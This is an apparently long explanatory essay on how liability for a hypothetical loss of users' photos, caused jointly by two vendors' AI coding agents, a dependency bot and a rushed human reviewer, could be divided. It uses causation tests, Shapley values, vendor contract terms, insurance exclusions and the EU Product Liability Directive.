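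An agent's own explanation deserves similar caution. Leith found that Claude correctly diagnosed the cause of a problem about 89 per cent of the time. In one wrong diagnosis, Claude told the user that a missing file was in a separate environment, when the file had never existed. Leith saw no sign that Claude favoured its own work when assessing it, but no money depended on the result. An expert using AI to search the records in a dispute between Vendor A and Vendor B would do better to choose a model that neither vendor supplies or uses, and to report a suspected cause only after a test on the code had confirmed it.

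## Dividing responsibility among several causes

After tests have shown why the photos disappeared, the photo company still has to work out how much of the €90,000 each party should bear. This is difficult even if we consider only three lapses: Vendor B's agent removed the guard, the dependency bot upgraded the library, and the employee missed the danger in review. Assume a careful review would have revealed the danger and the employee would then have refused the pull request.

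### When either mistake would have been enough

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, which all three lapses pass because each was necessary for the loss.

The answer is less certain for the missed review than for the two changes to the code. An expert can restore the guard and run the routine again, but can only guess what the employee would have noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* illustrates this problem with a sailor who drowns after someone destroyed the ship's life preserver. Nobody knows whether a shipmate would have thrown it in time or far enough.

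A harder problem arises when two lapses would each have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the old library already reported false matches for unreadable files, so only the guard protected the photos. Suppose also that the guard used the library to check whether another copy would remain, and that the new version always reports that one will.

| Altered case | Old version of the library | New version of the library |
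|---|---|---|
| **Guard kept** | The guard stops the deletion. No loss. | The guard gets a wrong answer and allows the deletion. Photos lost. |
| **Guard removed** | Nothing stops the deletion. Photos lost. | Nothing stops the deletion. Photos lost. |

Vendor B can now truthfully say that keeping the guard would not have prevented the harm, because the upgrade had made the guard useless. Whoever set up the bot can say that the upgrade made no difference, because the guard had been removed. This leaves the missed review as the only but-for cause of the harm.

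In the standard legal example, two carelessly lit fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. As Ferey and Dehez (2016) explain in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, a strict but-for test would excuse both people who lit them. Courts reject that result, and some instead ask whether each act contributed materially to the harm.

### Two broader tests

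The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test from earlier work by Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. In the altered case, all three lapses are causes, because the missed review forms one such set with the guard's removal and another with the upgrade.

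Deciding what counts as "enough" is difficult. If one clean-up job deletes the photos at 1 a.m., a second job set to delete them at 2 a.m. finds nothing left. Most people would say that only the first job caused the loss, but the second also seems sufficient for it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses a similar story about a woman who drinks poisoned tea and is shot dead before the poison works. Wright replies that the poison is a cause only if she was still alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the NESS test needs a definition of sufficiency to justify adding that condition.

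Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl avoid the problem by writing down a model first. The model lists the events that could have gone differently and gives a rule for how each depends on the others. If every event is 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the rules for the loss are:

*original case: loss = min(removal, upgrade, missed review)*

*altered case: loss = min(missed review, max(removal, upgrade))*

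Here min is 1 only if everything in the brackets is 1, and max is 1 if at least one thing is. An event is an actual cause of the loss under three conditions:

1. The event and the loss both happened.
2. The loss depends on the event in some version of the story, which may change other events. In that version, the event must still lead to the loss even if one resets any of the steps between them to what really happened.
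3. The description of the cause includes nothing superfluous, such as "removing the guard and renaming a variable".

In the altered case, the guard's removal qualifies because the loss would depend on it if the upgrade had not happened. The second clean-up job doesn't qualify. Without the first job, the loss would depend on the second, but the second job actually deleted nothing. If that fact is held fixed, the photos survive without the first job.

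This works only if the model includes a separate entry for whether the second job deleted anything. Halpern accepts that different models can give different answers and considers this an advantage, because the parties then have to argue about which model better describes the facts.

### Scoring each cause

Both tests give only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a score called the degree of responsibility:

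*degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)*

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the event decisive. An event that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins 6 to 5, each of the six supporters is decisive and scores 1. If the result is 11 to 0, five other people would have to change their votes before any one supporter became decisive, so each scores 1/6.

In the original photo case, all three lapses are already decisive, so each scores 1. In the altered case, the missed review still scores 1. The guard's removal and the upgrade each score 1/2, because each becomes decisive after one change, undoing the other.

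These scores don't divide the loss, because in the original case they add up to 3. Charging each party its score times €90,000 would raise €270,000. Scaling the scores down could make them add up to 1, but each would still count only the easiest way for an event to become decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) applies a version of the score to an example in which players 1 and 3 are jointly responsible for an outcome, and so are players 2 and 3. All three players score 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups.

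### The Shapley value

The Shapley value always divides exactly the whole loss. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and economists use it to share the costs or profits of joint activities. Applied to harm, it works as follows. Start with no lapses, add them one at a time, and charge each lapse for the extra loss that occurs when it is added. Do this for every possible order, then take each lapse's average charge. As a formula:

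*share of lapse i = sum over all S of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]*

*n* is the number of lapses, *S* is any group of lapses that doesn't include *i*, *s* is the number of lapses in *S*, and *v(S)* is the loss if only those lapses had happened. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. By definition, 0! is 1. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the lapses in *S* come before *i*. The second is the extra loss from adding *i* to *S*.

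In the original case, a lapse adds to the loss only if the other two are already present. The first bracket is then 2! × 0! ÷ 3! = 1/3, and the second is €90,000. Each lapse's share is therefore one third of the loss, or €30,000.

The altered case has six possible orders:

| Order | Lapse that completes the loss |
|---|---|
| Review, removal, upgrade | Removal |
| Review, upgrade, removal | Upgrade |
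| Removal, review, upgrade | Review |
| Removal, upgrade, review | Review |
| Upgrade, review, removal | Review |
| Upgrade, removal, review | Review |

The missed review completes the loss in four of the six orders, so its share is two thirds, or €60,000. The removal and the upgrade have shares of one sixth each, or €15,000. Ferey and Dehez's example of a polluted salmon pond has the same structure. The fish die if the pond contains more than 75 units of a chemical. One firm releases 50 units and two others release 30 each, so the first firm's release is necessary, and adding either of the others' is enough to kill the fish.

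The best argument for the Shapley value is a theorem that Ferey and Dehez (2016) cite in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*. It is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- The shares add up to the whole loss.
- Parties whose acts have the same effects pay the same.
- If a party's act adds at least as much harm as before in every combination, its share doesn't fall.

Anyone who dislikes the result must therefore reject at least one of the conditions. The second condition is the easiest to doubt, because an honest mistake and an act of sabotage can have the same effects.

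### Fault and foreseeability

Ferey and Dehez account for fault by giving each party a weight. In the original case, each party's share is its weight times the loss. If a court considered removing the guard twice as blameworthy as each of the other lapses, the weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the shares would be €45,000, €22,500 and €22,500.

Dehez and Ferey also use causation to limit how much fault can affect each party's share. They propose that no party should pay less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than the harm it added to what the others caused. Suppose the company could have restored €30,000 worth of the deleted photos from a backup, but an agent from Vendor C then erased the backup. Vendor C would pay between nothing and €30,000, depending on the weights. If Vendor C and the parties behind the three original lapses all had equal weights, it would pay a quarter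 of the €30,000, or €7,500. In the original case, each lapse would have caused nothing alone and added the full €90,000 to the other two, so the limits allow any division and the court can decide the shares by fault alone.

In the altered case, the limits conflict with the Shapley value. Neither the guard's removal nor the upgrade added to the harm that the other two lapses would have caused without it, so the limits would assign the whole €90,000 to the missed review. Vendor B could therefore object to paying even €15,000. But if that objection succeeded, two mistakes would excuse each other, as with the two fires. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) adds that the but-for test can give people too little reason to take care.

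Vendor B might still win in court, because in the altered case both changes did harm only by disabling a safeguard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, courts in the English-speaking world mostly impose no liability when two people each disable a safeguard and either act would have been enough on its own, even though they hold both people liable in the case of the two fires.

Foreseeability needs a separate calculation. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what somebody knew before acting. Suppose that, in the original case, Vendor B's staff had reason to expect that the employee would approve the code anyway, and that there was a 10 per cent chance of an upgrade that would make the guard necessary. The degree of blame for removing the guard would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. If they should have known that such an upgrade was 90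 per cent likely, it would be 0.9. Halpern notes that lawyers may argue over which state of knowledge to use. A court could take the degree of blame into account when choosing the weights, although it isn't a share of the loss either.

### Control and the position of the reviewer

The Shapley value can be harsh on reviewers because every change must pass through them. Suppose any of *m* technical lapses would cause the loss if the reviewer missed it. The missed review completes the loss unless it comes first in the order, so its share is *m* ÷ (*m* + 1). The reviewer's share therefore grows as the agents make more mistakes, from two thirds with two lapses to three quarters with three and 90 per cent with nine.

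Giving a share of responsibility to an employee who has six minutes to review each change seems unfair. It would assign a numerical share of blame to someone in what Elish calls the moral crumple zone. One answer is to give the missed review a low weight. Another is that the employer would normally pay the employee's share and decides how many changes each reviewer gets. The second answer is stronger if the employer does control the workload, but it depends on counting the employer and employee as a single party.

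### Who counts as a party

The photo company is also responsible for the dependency bot. If the company pays for the upgrade and the missed review as separate lapses, it bears €60,000 in the original case and Vendor B bears €30,000. If the company counts as one party with one combined lapse, the case has two necessary causes and each party bears €45,000. In the altered case, combining the company's lapses reduces Vendor B's share from €15,000 to nothing, because those lapses alone would have caused the whole loss.

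Adding parties also changes the result. Vendor A's deletion routine and the library maintainers' decision were necessary for the original loss too. If all five acts are included, each act's share is €18,000. Vendor A would reasonably object that its code was safe when its agent wrote it, but leaving Vendor A out for that reason means judging fault before calculating the shares.

Splitting one vendor's work between two agents shows how arbitrary the choice can be. Suppose that Vendor B uses two agents in the original case, and that each counts as a separate party:

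| Vendor B's agents | Vendor B's total | Upgrade | Missed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent removes the guard | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Two agents must both agree to remove it | €45,000 | €22,500 | €22,500 |
| Either of two agents can have it removed, and both ask for this | €15,000 | €37,500 | €37,500 |

In the last row, Vendor B halves its share by running a second agent that makes the same mistake. In the second row, it pays more because it took the seemingly sensible precaution of requiring two agents to agree. Counting each company once, however many agents it runs, would prevent both results. A court would need to adopt this rule before anyone knew whom it favoured.

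Whether an action counts as a cause can also depend on which alternatives the model allows. Halpern describes one factory that discharges 15 units of waste and another that discharges 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. If the first factory could only discharge all 15 units or none, the second factory's waste is not a cause. If the first could have discharged 4 units instead, the second factory's waste is a cause, because the injury would then have depended on it.

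### Blame in teams of agents

Researchers have studied similar rules for teams of AI agents. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, consider agents that repeatedly choose actions towards a shared goal. The total blame is the gap between the team's performance and the best it could have achieved. They prove that no method can always meet all four of these conditions:

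- It distributes all the blame.
- It gives equal blame to agents that contribute equally to the gap.
- It gives no blame to an agent that contributes nothing to the gap.
- It never gives an agent more blame for behaving in a way that makes the team perform as well or better, if the other agents' behaviour stays the same.

The Shapley value fails the last condition. In one simulation, two agents controlled a single character moving across a grid. The second agent could override the first but incurred a penalty for doing so, and it planned its overrides using an estimate of how the first behaved. The team did best when this estimate was correct, but some incorrect estimates gave the second agent less Shapley blame. This happens because the Shapley value also depends on how well the second agent's behaviour would have worked with a better partner, so adapting to a poor partner can increase its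 blame. This matters less in the photo case, where each party either commits a lapse or doesn't, and a party that avoids its lapse receives no blame.

The alternatives also have problems. The Banzhaf index resembles the Shapley value but gives every group of lapses the same weight. In the altered photo case, the charges would total €112,500, more than the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation, which never assigns more than the total blame and meets a weaker version of the last condition. In the same case, the charges would be €30,000 for the missed review and about €17,140 for each technical lapse, leaving about €25,700 unpaid. That shortfall may be acceptable for evaluating agents, but it would leave the photo company's users with part of the loss.

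Triantafyllou and colleagues also suggest that an agent shouldn't receive more blame just because its behaviour is uncertain. In their simulations, calculating blame from a best guess typically gave an agent too much. A more cautious method avoided this, but assigned less blame in total as uncertainty grew. The principle is attractive when nobody could have kept better records, but in a dispute between companies it could reward Vendor B for deleting its session log.

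### Use in legal disputes

Ferey and Dehez argue that weighted Shapley shares match the two steps in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law on civil wrongs. The first step divides the damage by causation as far as possible, and the second divides what remains by responsibility. Bruno Deffains writes in his introduction to their article that French law also considers the seriousness of each party's fault and its causal role. In *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter (2022) propose using the Shapley value to divide compensation among companies that fixed prices together.

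These arguments support using the formula but aren't evidence that judges calculate it. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, consider systems that combine agents from several providers. They say courts could divide liability by each provider's contribution to the harm, but they don't favour this because contributions are hard to estimate. When courts can't separate the causes, they use joint and several liability, which lets the injured person recover the whole loss from any liable party.

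The Shapley value could still help divide the cost after the users recover damages. Suppose they recover €90,000 from the photo company, which then seeks a contribution from Vendor B. In the original case, equal weights would put Vendor B's share at a starting point of €30,000 if the company's upgrade and missed review count separately, or €45,000 if the company counts as one party. That choice alone changes the share by €15,000, so Gabison and Xian's advice to settle the division by contract beforehand makes sense.

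## What vendor contracts and insurance policies say

The photo company already has contracts with both its vendors, but it probably didn't negotiate them. Most customers accept a vendor's standard terms when they open an account, and those terms leave most losses with the customer.

### Clauses that move a loss

Four kinds of clause matter most:

- **Warranty disclaimer:** the vendor supplies the product "as is" and withdraws promises about quality that the law might otherwise add to the sale.
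- **Duty to check output:** the customer must decide whether the agent's work is fit to use.
- **Liability cap:** the vendor never owes the customer more than a set amount, usually based on recent fees. Many vendors also refuse to pay for some types of loss at all.
- **Indemnity:** one party promises to cover the other's costs if an outsider brings a particular kind of claim.

These clauses don't bind the users who lost their photos, because a contract binds only its parties and the users agreed to nothing with Vendor A or Vendor B. If liability law lets a user sue Vendor B, the cap in Vendor B's contract with the photo company doesn't limit that claim. An indemnity only determines which company ends up paying. The users can't rely on the vendors' contracts either. For example, Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers business use of Cursor, gives no rights to outsiders except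 Anysphere's affiliates. However, the users presumably accepted the photo company's terms, which may contain another cap.

### Fourteen documents from nine providers

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, including OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic and Cursor. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses under four headings: ownership, responsibility and liability, data handling, and automated or delegated use. They discussed unclear cases until they agreed. For example, they put OpenAI's statement that users own the output under ownership, and its instruction that users evaluate that output under responsibility.

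Under all of the providers' terms, users own what the agent produces and are responsible for its correctness and legality, however much the agent did by itself. Treude considers this coherent for a tool that makes suggestions to a person watching closely, but doubts it suits agents that plan and carry out large changes.

The sample is uneven. Its only Amazon document is a service level agreement from 2023, a type of contract that mainly covers service reliability. For Anthropic and Cursor, it includes the terms for individuals but not for businesses. Contracts also change quickly. The researchers last opened the documents on 12 February 2026, and according to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, the Copilot business terms they read apply only to licences bought before 5 March.

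Newer wording mentions agents more often but still makes the customer responsible for them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions that agentic features take, and require them to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. GitHub has a similar rule for machine accounts, which people set up to perform automated tasks. Several people may direct such an account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". If the photo company's dependency bot uses a machine account, the account's owner answers to GitHub for what the bot does.

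The word "agent" can mislead here, because in law an agent is someone who acts for another person and owes them duties. Under OpenAI's January 2026 business agreement, OpenAI and its customer are not each other's agents, according to Loyal Agents, a project that catalogues AI companies' terms.

### Consumer terms and business terms

Anysphere words its terms for Cursor, which it has renamed Grok Build, differently for individuals and businesses. Schneider (2025) recorded in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* that Cursor added a list of its AI's weaknesses in June 2025, along with a warning that users bear all the risks of its suggestions. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to individuals, still make users responsible for "evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" suggestions. Businesses are responsible for "evaluating all risks", but the wording does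 not mention bearing them.

Under both versions, a customer who turns on a feature that runs suggested code without anyone reviewing it assumes all the risks, expressly including data loss. The customer must also provide the safeguards, testing and monitoring.

Anthropic also has separate terms for the two groups, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The main differences are as follows:

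| | Anthropic, consumer | Anthropic, business | Anysphere, individual | Anysphere, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most the vendor owes** | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, but no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| **Lost data** | No damages of any kind | No damages for data lost as an indirect result | No damages for indirect losses | No damages, direct or indirect |
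| **Promise about how well the product works** | None | None | None | It will substantially match its documentation |
| **Vendor covers copyright and similar claims** | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Someone who pays $10 a month has paid $60 in six months, so the $100 minimum applies. At $200 a month, the cap would be $1,200. Both companies say these limits apply only as far as the law allows.

Individuals can also owe the vendor money. Anthropic's consumer terms require them to cover its losses from claims over any product they build with its services. Suppose a freelance developer had written the deletion routine on a consumer plan, and the users sued Anthropic. The developer could owe Anthropic the full cost of the claim, while Anthropic's liability to the developer would be capped at six months' fees or $100. Anthropic's business customers promise to cover only claims about the data they supply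 and about prohibited uses.

### Indemnities for code with several editors

Vendors indemnify businesses against intellectual property claims, such as a claim that an agent's code copies somebody's program, but not against losses such as deleted photos.

A vendor's indemnity for copied code is less certain when several vendors' agents edit the same code. OpenAI's indemnity for output doesn't apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". It also doesn't apply if anyone modified the output or used it with another company's products. Read literally, that exclusion could remove the indemnity for a file as soon as a second vendor's agent edits it, even if the edit is unrelated to the copied lines.

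Anysphere and Anthropic use narrower exclusions. Anysphere's exclusion for modified code applies only if the alleged infringement relates to the modification. Anthropic's applies only to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's changes or from a combination with other technology. A customer who relies on either indemnity may therefore have to show which agent wrote the disputed lines, and a squash merge makes that difficult.

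Vendors often exclude preview features from their indemnities, as OpenAI and Anysphere do. Since July 2025, GitHub has given its business customers an uncapped indemnity for preview software and its output, according to its *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025). Individual users don't have this indemnity.

### Two contracts and the lost photos

Suppose Vendor A uses Anthropic's business terms, Vendor B uses Anysphere's, and the photo company pays each €500 a month. The company has compensated its users for the €90,000 and wants some of it back.

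The customer's claim against Vendor A would be weak under any contract, because the code was safe when Vendor A's agent wrote it. Vendor A could also argue that the customer had agreed to evaluate the output before using it, with human review where appropriate.

The claim against Vendor B has more behind it, but the contract leaves little to recover:

1. Vendor B promised that its product would substantially match the documentation. Removing one guard probably doesn't break that promise, unless the documentation promised something more specific.
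2. The company agreed to evaluate the risks of the agent's suggestions, and its employee approved this one.
3. Vendor B doesn't pay for lost data. The company could reply that it lost money, which it paid to its users, but Vendor B would then call this an indirect loss, and the contract excludes those too.
4. If the company wins all these arguments, the cap limits its recovery to €6,000. Equal Shapley shares would have put Vendor B's part at €30,000 or €45,000.

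Proof of gross negligence would remove the cap, but not the exclusion for lost data. OpenAI's business agreement, published in May 2025, is more generous because its exception for gross negligence applies to both the cap and the exclusion of indirect losses.

The clause on automatic execution probably wouldn't apply, because a person approved the change. If the company had let an agent approve it and released the result automatically, Vendor B could argue that the company had accepted the risk of data loss in advance.

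Neither contract has a rule for harm that arises only when the two vendors' work is combined. Each sets out what one vendor owes its customer, and the vendors have promised each other nothing. A European customer would also have to take its claim against Vendor A to a single arbitrator in Dublin, and its claim against Vendor B to a court in one of two Texas counties, unless the customer's national law forbids this. Vendor B's customers also agree not to seek to join other parties' claims to their own without Vendor B's consent. Each vendor could therefore blame the other in a hearing that the other doesn't attend, and the photo company could lose both cases.

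Vendor B's customers can also lose a claim by waiting too long. They must bring claims under American state law within two years of the event, and claims under federal law within one, even if they discover the event later. The period could therefore end before anyone looks for an old photo.

### How insurers have responded

General liability insurance pays when a business injures people or damages their property. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the American insurance agents' association Big I, describes them. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising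 injury, and the third applies to policies for products and completed work.

Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes a policy's coverage for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include systems that create code. It has no exception for harm with several causes. If an agent's edit and an ordinary bot's upgrade combined to cause a fire in a customer's building, the insurer could refuse the whole claim because of the agent's edit, and the policyholder would cite the bot's upgrade in response.

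The exclusion might make no difference for the lost photos. Standard American general liability policies don't treat electronic data as tangible property, so they would be unlikely to pay for deleted files anyway. The photo company has a better chance of coverage under its cyber insurance or its technology errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes in technology services. The law firm Fenwick explains that such policies used to cover AI losses without mentioning AI. Insurers now define coverage more precisely, usually by adding exclusions.

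Some of these exclusions are very broad. The insurer Berkley has one for any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". As worded, that would include an agent that a supplier used without the policyholder's knowledge.

It is less clear how many policies now contain an exclusion. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, describes the broadest ISO form as "beginning to appear". *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have gone from "discussing to implementing" exclusions. A co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would adopt the ISO forms immediately, but Testudo sells cover for losses those forms exclude.

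Testudo's policy is for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. It covers outsiders' financial losses from negligent errors in AI output, as well as injury, property damage and intellectual property claims. The photo company might qualify, but Vendor B would not, because Testudo doesn't yet insure AI vendors. It says traditional technology policies cover them. Munich Re and Armilla also offer AI cover.

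A claim that a policy would otherwise cover can fail because of timing. In *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026), David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, explains that errors-and-omissions policies usually cover claims made during the policy period, whenever the mistake happened, but some exclude mistakes made before a set date. If the routine deleted photos in 2026 and users complained in 2027, the company would need a 2027 policy with a cutoff date before the mistake. If another company bought the photo company while the routine was still deleting photos, the old policy might exclude the claim because some of the conduct came after the sale, and the new policy might exclude it because some came before.

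Zorz reports that insurers now ask applicants for records of how they govern AI, including tests for bias and procedures for human review. An insurer may later treat the answers as promises and refuse a claim if they were untrue. A company that writes "an employee reviews every change" takes that risk if the employee has only six minutes for each one. Bias tests would reveal little about the photo company's deletion system. An insurer would learn more from the company's rules for merging code, its test results and the list of bots that can change the system.

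### Should the customer carry the risk?

Vendors argue that the customer has control, since it decides which files an agent can reach, which tests must pass and when to release the result. Vendor B can't know whether a piece of code will delete family photos or sort recipes. The photo company did know, and it still let a bot change the library without testing an unreadable file. Vendors also point to price. At €500 a month, Vendor B would need 15 years of this customer's fees to pay for one €90,000 loss. Anthropic and Anysphere both tell individual users that they wouldn't offer their services on these terms without the limits.

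One argument against holding customers responsible is that they may be unable to check an agent's work, which, as Treude points out, gets harder as agents do more. Some vendors also market their agents as reducing the need for human review. Anysphere, for example, has an agent that approves changes, yet its customers remain responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. Vendor B can study its agent's mistakes across many customers and correct them for everyone, while each customer sees only its own. Small customers can rarely negotiate better terms.

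Control is a good reason to leave customers with losses that their own tests, permissions or backups should have prevented. It is a weaker reason when an agent fails at the job the vendor sold it to do, such as finding dangerous changes. The photo case has elements of both, because Vendor B's agent was right about the old library and the company's bot installed the new one. It seems fair for the company to bear most of the loss, but limiting Vendor B's liability to €6,000 or nothing is harder to defend.

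A customer with enough bargaining power could ask both vendors for a higher liability cap for specified failures, a promise to keep session logs, and a single tribunal for disputes that involve both. Anysphere's terms allow this, because a signed order form takes precedence over the standard agreement.

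## Product liability in the European Union

The vendors' contracts don't bind the users who lost their photos, but those users still need a legal ground for a claim. Product liability law will soon give people in the EU a fairly strong one. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

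EU countries must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products first supplied from that date. In this example, the photo company first offers its program in January 2027, in a country that has done this. No court has yet applied the new rules, so parts of what follows are predictions.

### Who can claim, and for what

Only individuals can claim for their losses. An insurer that has compensated a user may take over the user's claim, and national law may let others, such as consumer organisations, sue on behalf of many users.

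| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, except data used for work, even partly |
| Financial loss without any of the damage above | No |
| Distress and other non-material loss | Only if it results from the damage above and national law compensates it |

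The rule for data is stricter than the rule for property. Someone who uses a laptop for both work and private life can claim if a defective product destroys it. But a photographer who also shows a digital family portrait to clients can't claim for losing the file. This difference is meant to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits, according to the directive's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its aims).

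Financial loss counts only if it results from a listed kind of damage. A user who pays a specialist to recover deleted family photos can claim the cost. But a freelancer who loses a day's income when the photo service goes offline can't claim that income, because the outage destroyed none of their data.

The users might not recover the whole €90,000. Anyone who can restore their photos from a free backup has suffered no material loss. Family photos also have little market value, and national law determines how far a court can compensate sentimental value. But small claims become easier. Januschewsky notes that Austria's €500 deductible for property damage will disappear. Under that deductible, 900 Austrian users who had each lost photos worth €100 would have received nothing, even if a court had treated the photos as property.

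### The photo company as manufacturer

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on a user's phone or on a company's servers. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has somebody else develop it, or sells it under their own name. The photo company is therefore the manufacturer even if agents wrote every line. The directive doesn't apply to services as such, but its recitals expressly include software supplied as a service, so arguing that the company sells storage looks like a weak defence.

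A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A program that deletes the only copy of somebody's photo is surely defective. A warning that AI-written code may contain mistakes wouldn't change this, because a manufacturer can't make a dangerous product safe by listing its dangers.

The company would be liable even if the employee had spent a whole day reviewing the pull request. The employee isn't one of the businesses that the directive makes liable, so users would have to rely on other national law to sue the employee personally. In this respect, strict liability helps keep responsibility from shifting to the employee, as happens in a moral crumple zone.

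A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The photo company couldn't prove this, since a single test with an unreadable file would have revealed it. The company also can't use its terms of service to cap or exclude what it owes users under the directive.

Users have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the company first supplied the product. Someone who first looks for an old photo in 2030 could therefore still claim.

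### Did Vendor B supply a component or a tool?

Users would also want to sue Vendor B, especially if the photo company can't pay. The maker of a defective component, such as a car brake, is liable alongside the product's manufacturer if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer built it in or agreed to this. There is no equivalent rule for the maker of a tool, such as the robot that fitted the brake.

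An AI system that runs inside a product can be a component. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the example of a model that helps drive an automated car. If the model makes the car hit someone, its developer would be liable alongside the car's manufacturer, unless the model is non-commercial open-source software. Vendor B's agent, however, edited the photo program's source code before release and never runs inside the program, so the component would have to be the code.

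The recitals appear to rule this out, because they treat "the mere source code of software" as information, and information isn't a product. But according to the blog KI Codex, Raphael Brenner argues in a 2024 article that a developer who hands source code to a manufacturer can still be liable, because the developer may count as the maker of a defective component once the manufacturer turns the code into a product.

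The directive's wording partly supports Brenner. The directive defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible", that somebody integrates into a product or connects to it. Under the recitals, suppliers of components added without the product manufacturer's agreement are liable only "where the component itself is a product". That condition would be unnecessary if every component had to be a product.

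If Brenner is right, Vendor A probably supplied a component, because its agent wrote the deletion routine in the finished program. Vendor A could reply that the photo company wrote the routine itself and used the agent as a tool, as someone might use a word processor to write a letter. This comparison fits an agent that completes lines as a person types better than one that takes a task and returns a finished routine. Vendor A's stronger defence is that the component wasn't defective when Vendor A supplied it. To prove this, it would need the original commit, because in the squashed one its agent appears to have written the routine without a guard.

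Vendor B's position is less clear, because its agent only deleted lines and none of its code is in the program. Users could argue that Vendor B returned a revised file and that this file was the defective component. If a court rejected that argument, only Vendor A would count as having supplied a component, even though Vendor B's agent removed the protection.

Users could instead argue that the review agent is a defective product. It is software, Vendor B sells it, and an injured person can claim without having bought it. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, a court must also consider whether it failed to prevent that damage. The recitals mention smoke alarms, and a review agent sold to catch dangerous changes is similar.

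Vendor B could respond that its agent was right about the version of the library it checked, and that the agent's output was only information. According to KI Codex, output isn't a product, but bad output can be a symptom of defective software. A single mistaken edit would be weak evidence of a defect, but repeated tests in which the agent often removed necessary guards would be much better evidence.

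On these facts, Vendor B's agent seems better described as a tool, though a court could reasonably disagree. It is also unclear whether the rules extend to other AI products, such as chatbots and similar consumer services, a question raised in the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime*. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) warns that people who deploy AI-generated code could face disproportionate liability for flaws they couldn't reasonably have detected. It suggests that the directive may spread this liability to the AI system's developer, but for coding agents that depends on whether courts treat them as tools or components.

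### When several companies contribute

The directive's rules for shared products would affect each party roughly as follows:

| Party | Could users claim against it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Photo company | Yes, as the manufacturer |
| Vendor A | Probably not, if it can prove that its code was safe when supplied |
| Vendor B | Unsettled |
| The model developer behind Vendor B's agent | Probably only if the agent is a defective product and the model made it so |
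| Maintainers of the comparison library | No, if they supply it non-commercially |

The photo company is responsible for defects in the free library it included. The maintainers are exempt as long as they develop and supply the library outside a commercial activity. Putting the library in a public repository isn't in itself a commercial activity, but charging for it is. Supplying it in exchange for personal data is also commercial, unless the maintainers use the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

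A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after it supplied the product. It can't do so if the defect came from software under its control, including updates. Control includes agreeing to let somebody else supply the update. If the dependency bot had upgraded the library a month after launch, the photo company would still be liable, because it had authorised the bot to make such changes. Making it technically possible to connect an outsider's component, or failing to forbid it, doesn't by itself count as agreement.

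Someone who substantially changes a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The vendors' agents worked on the photo program before release and with the company's permission, so this rule doesn't apply to them. It would apply to a reseller that bought the program, had an agent rewrite the deletion routine, and sold the result under its own name. The reseller could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the program its changes didn't affect, but that would be difficult if old and new code together caused the harm.

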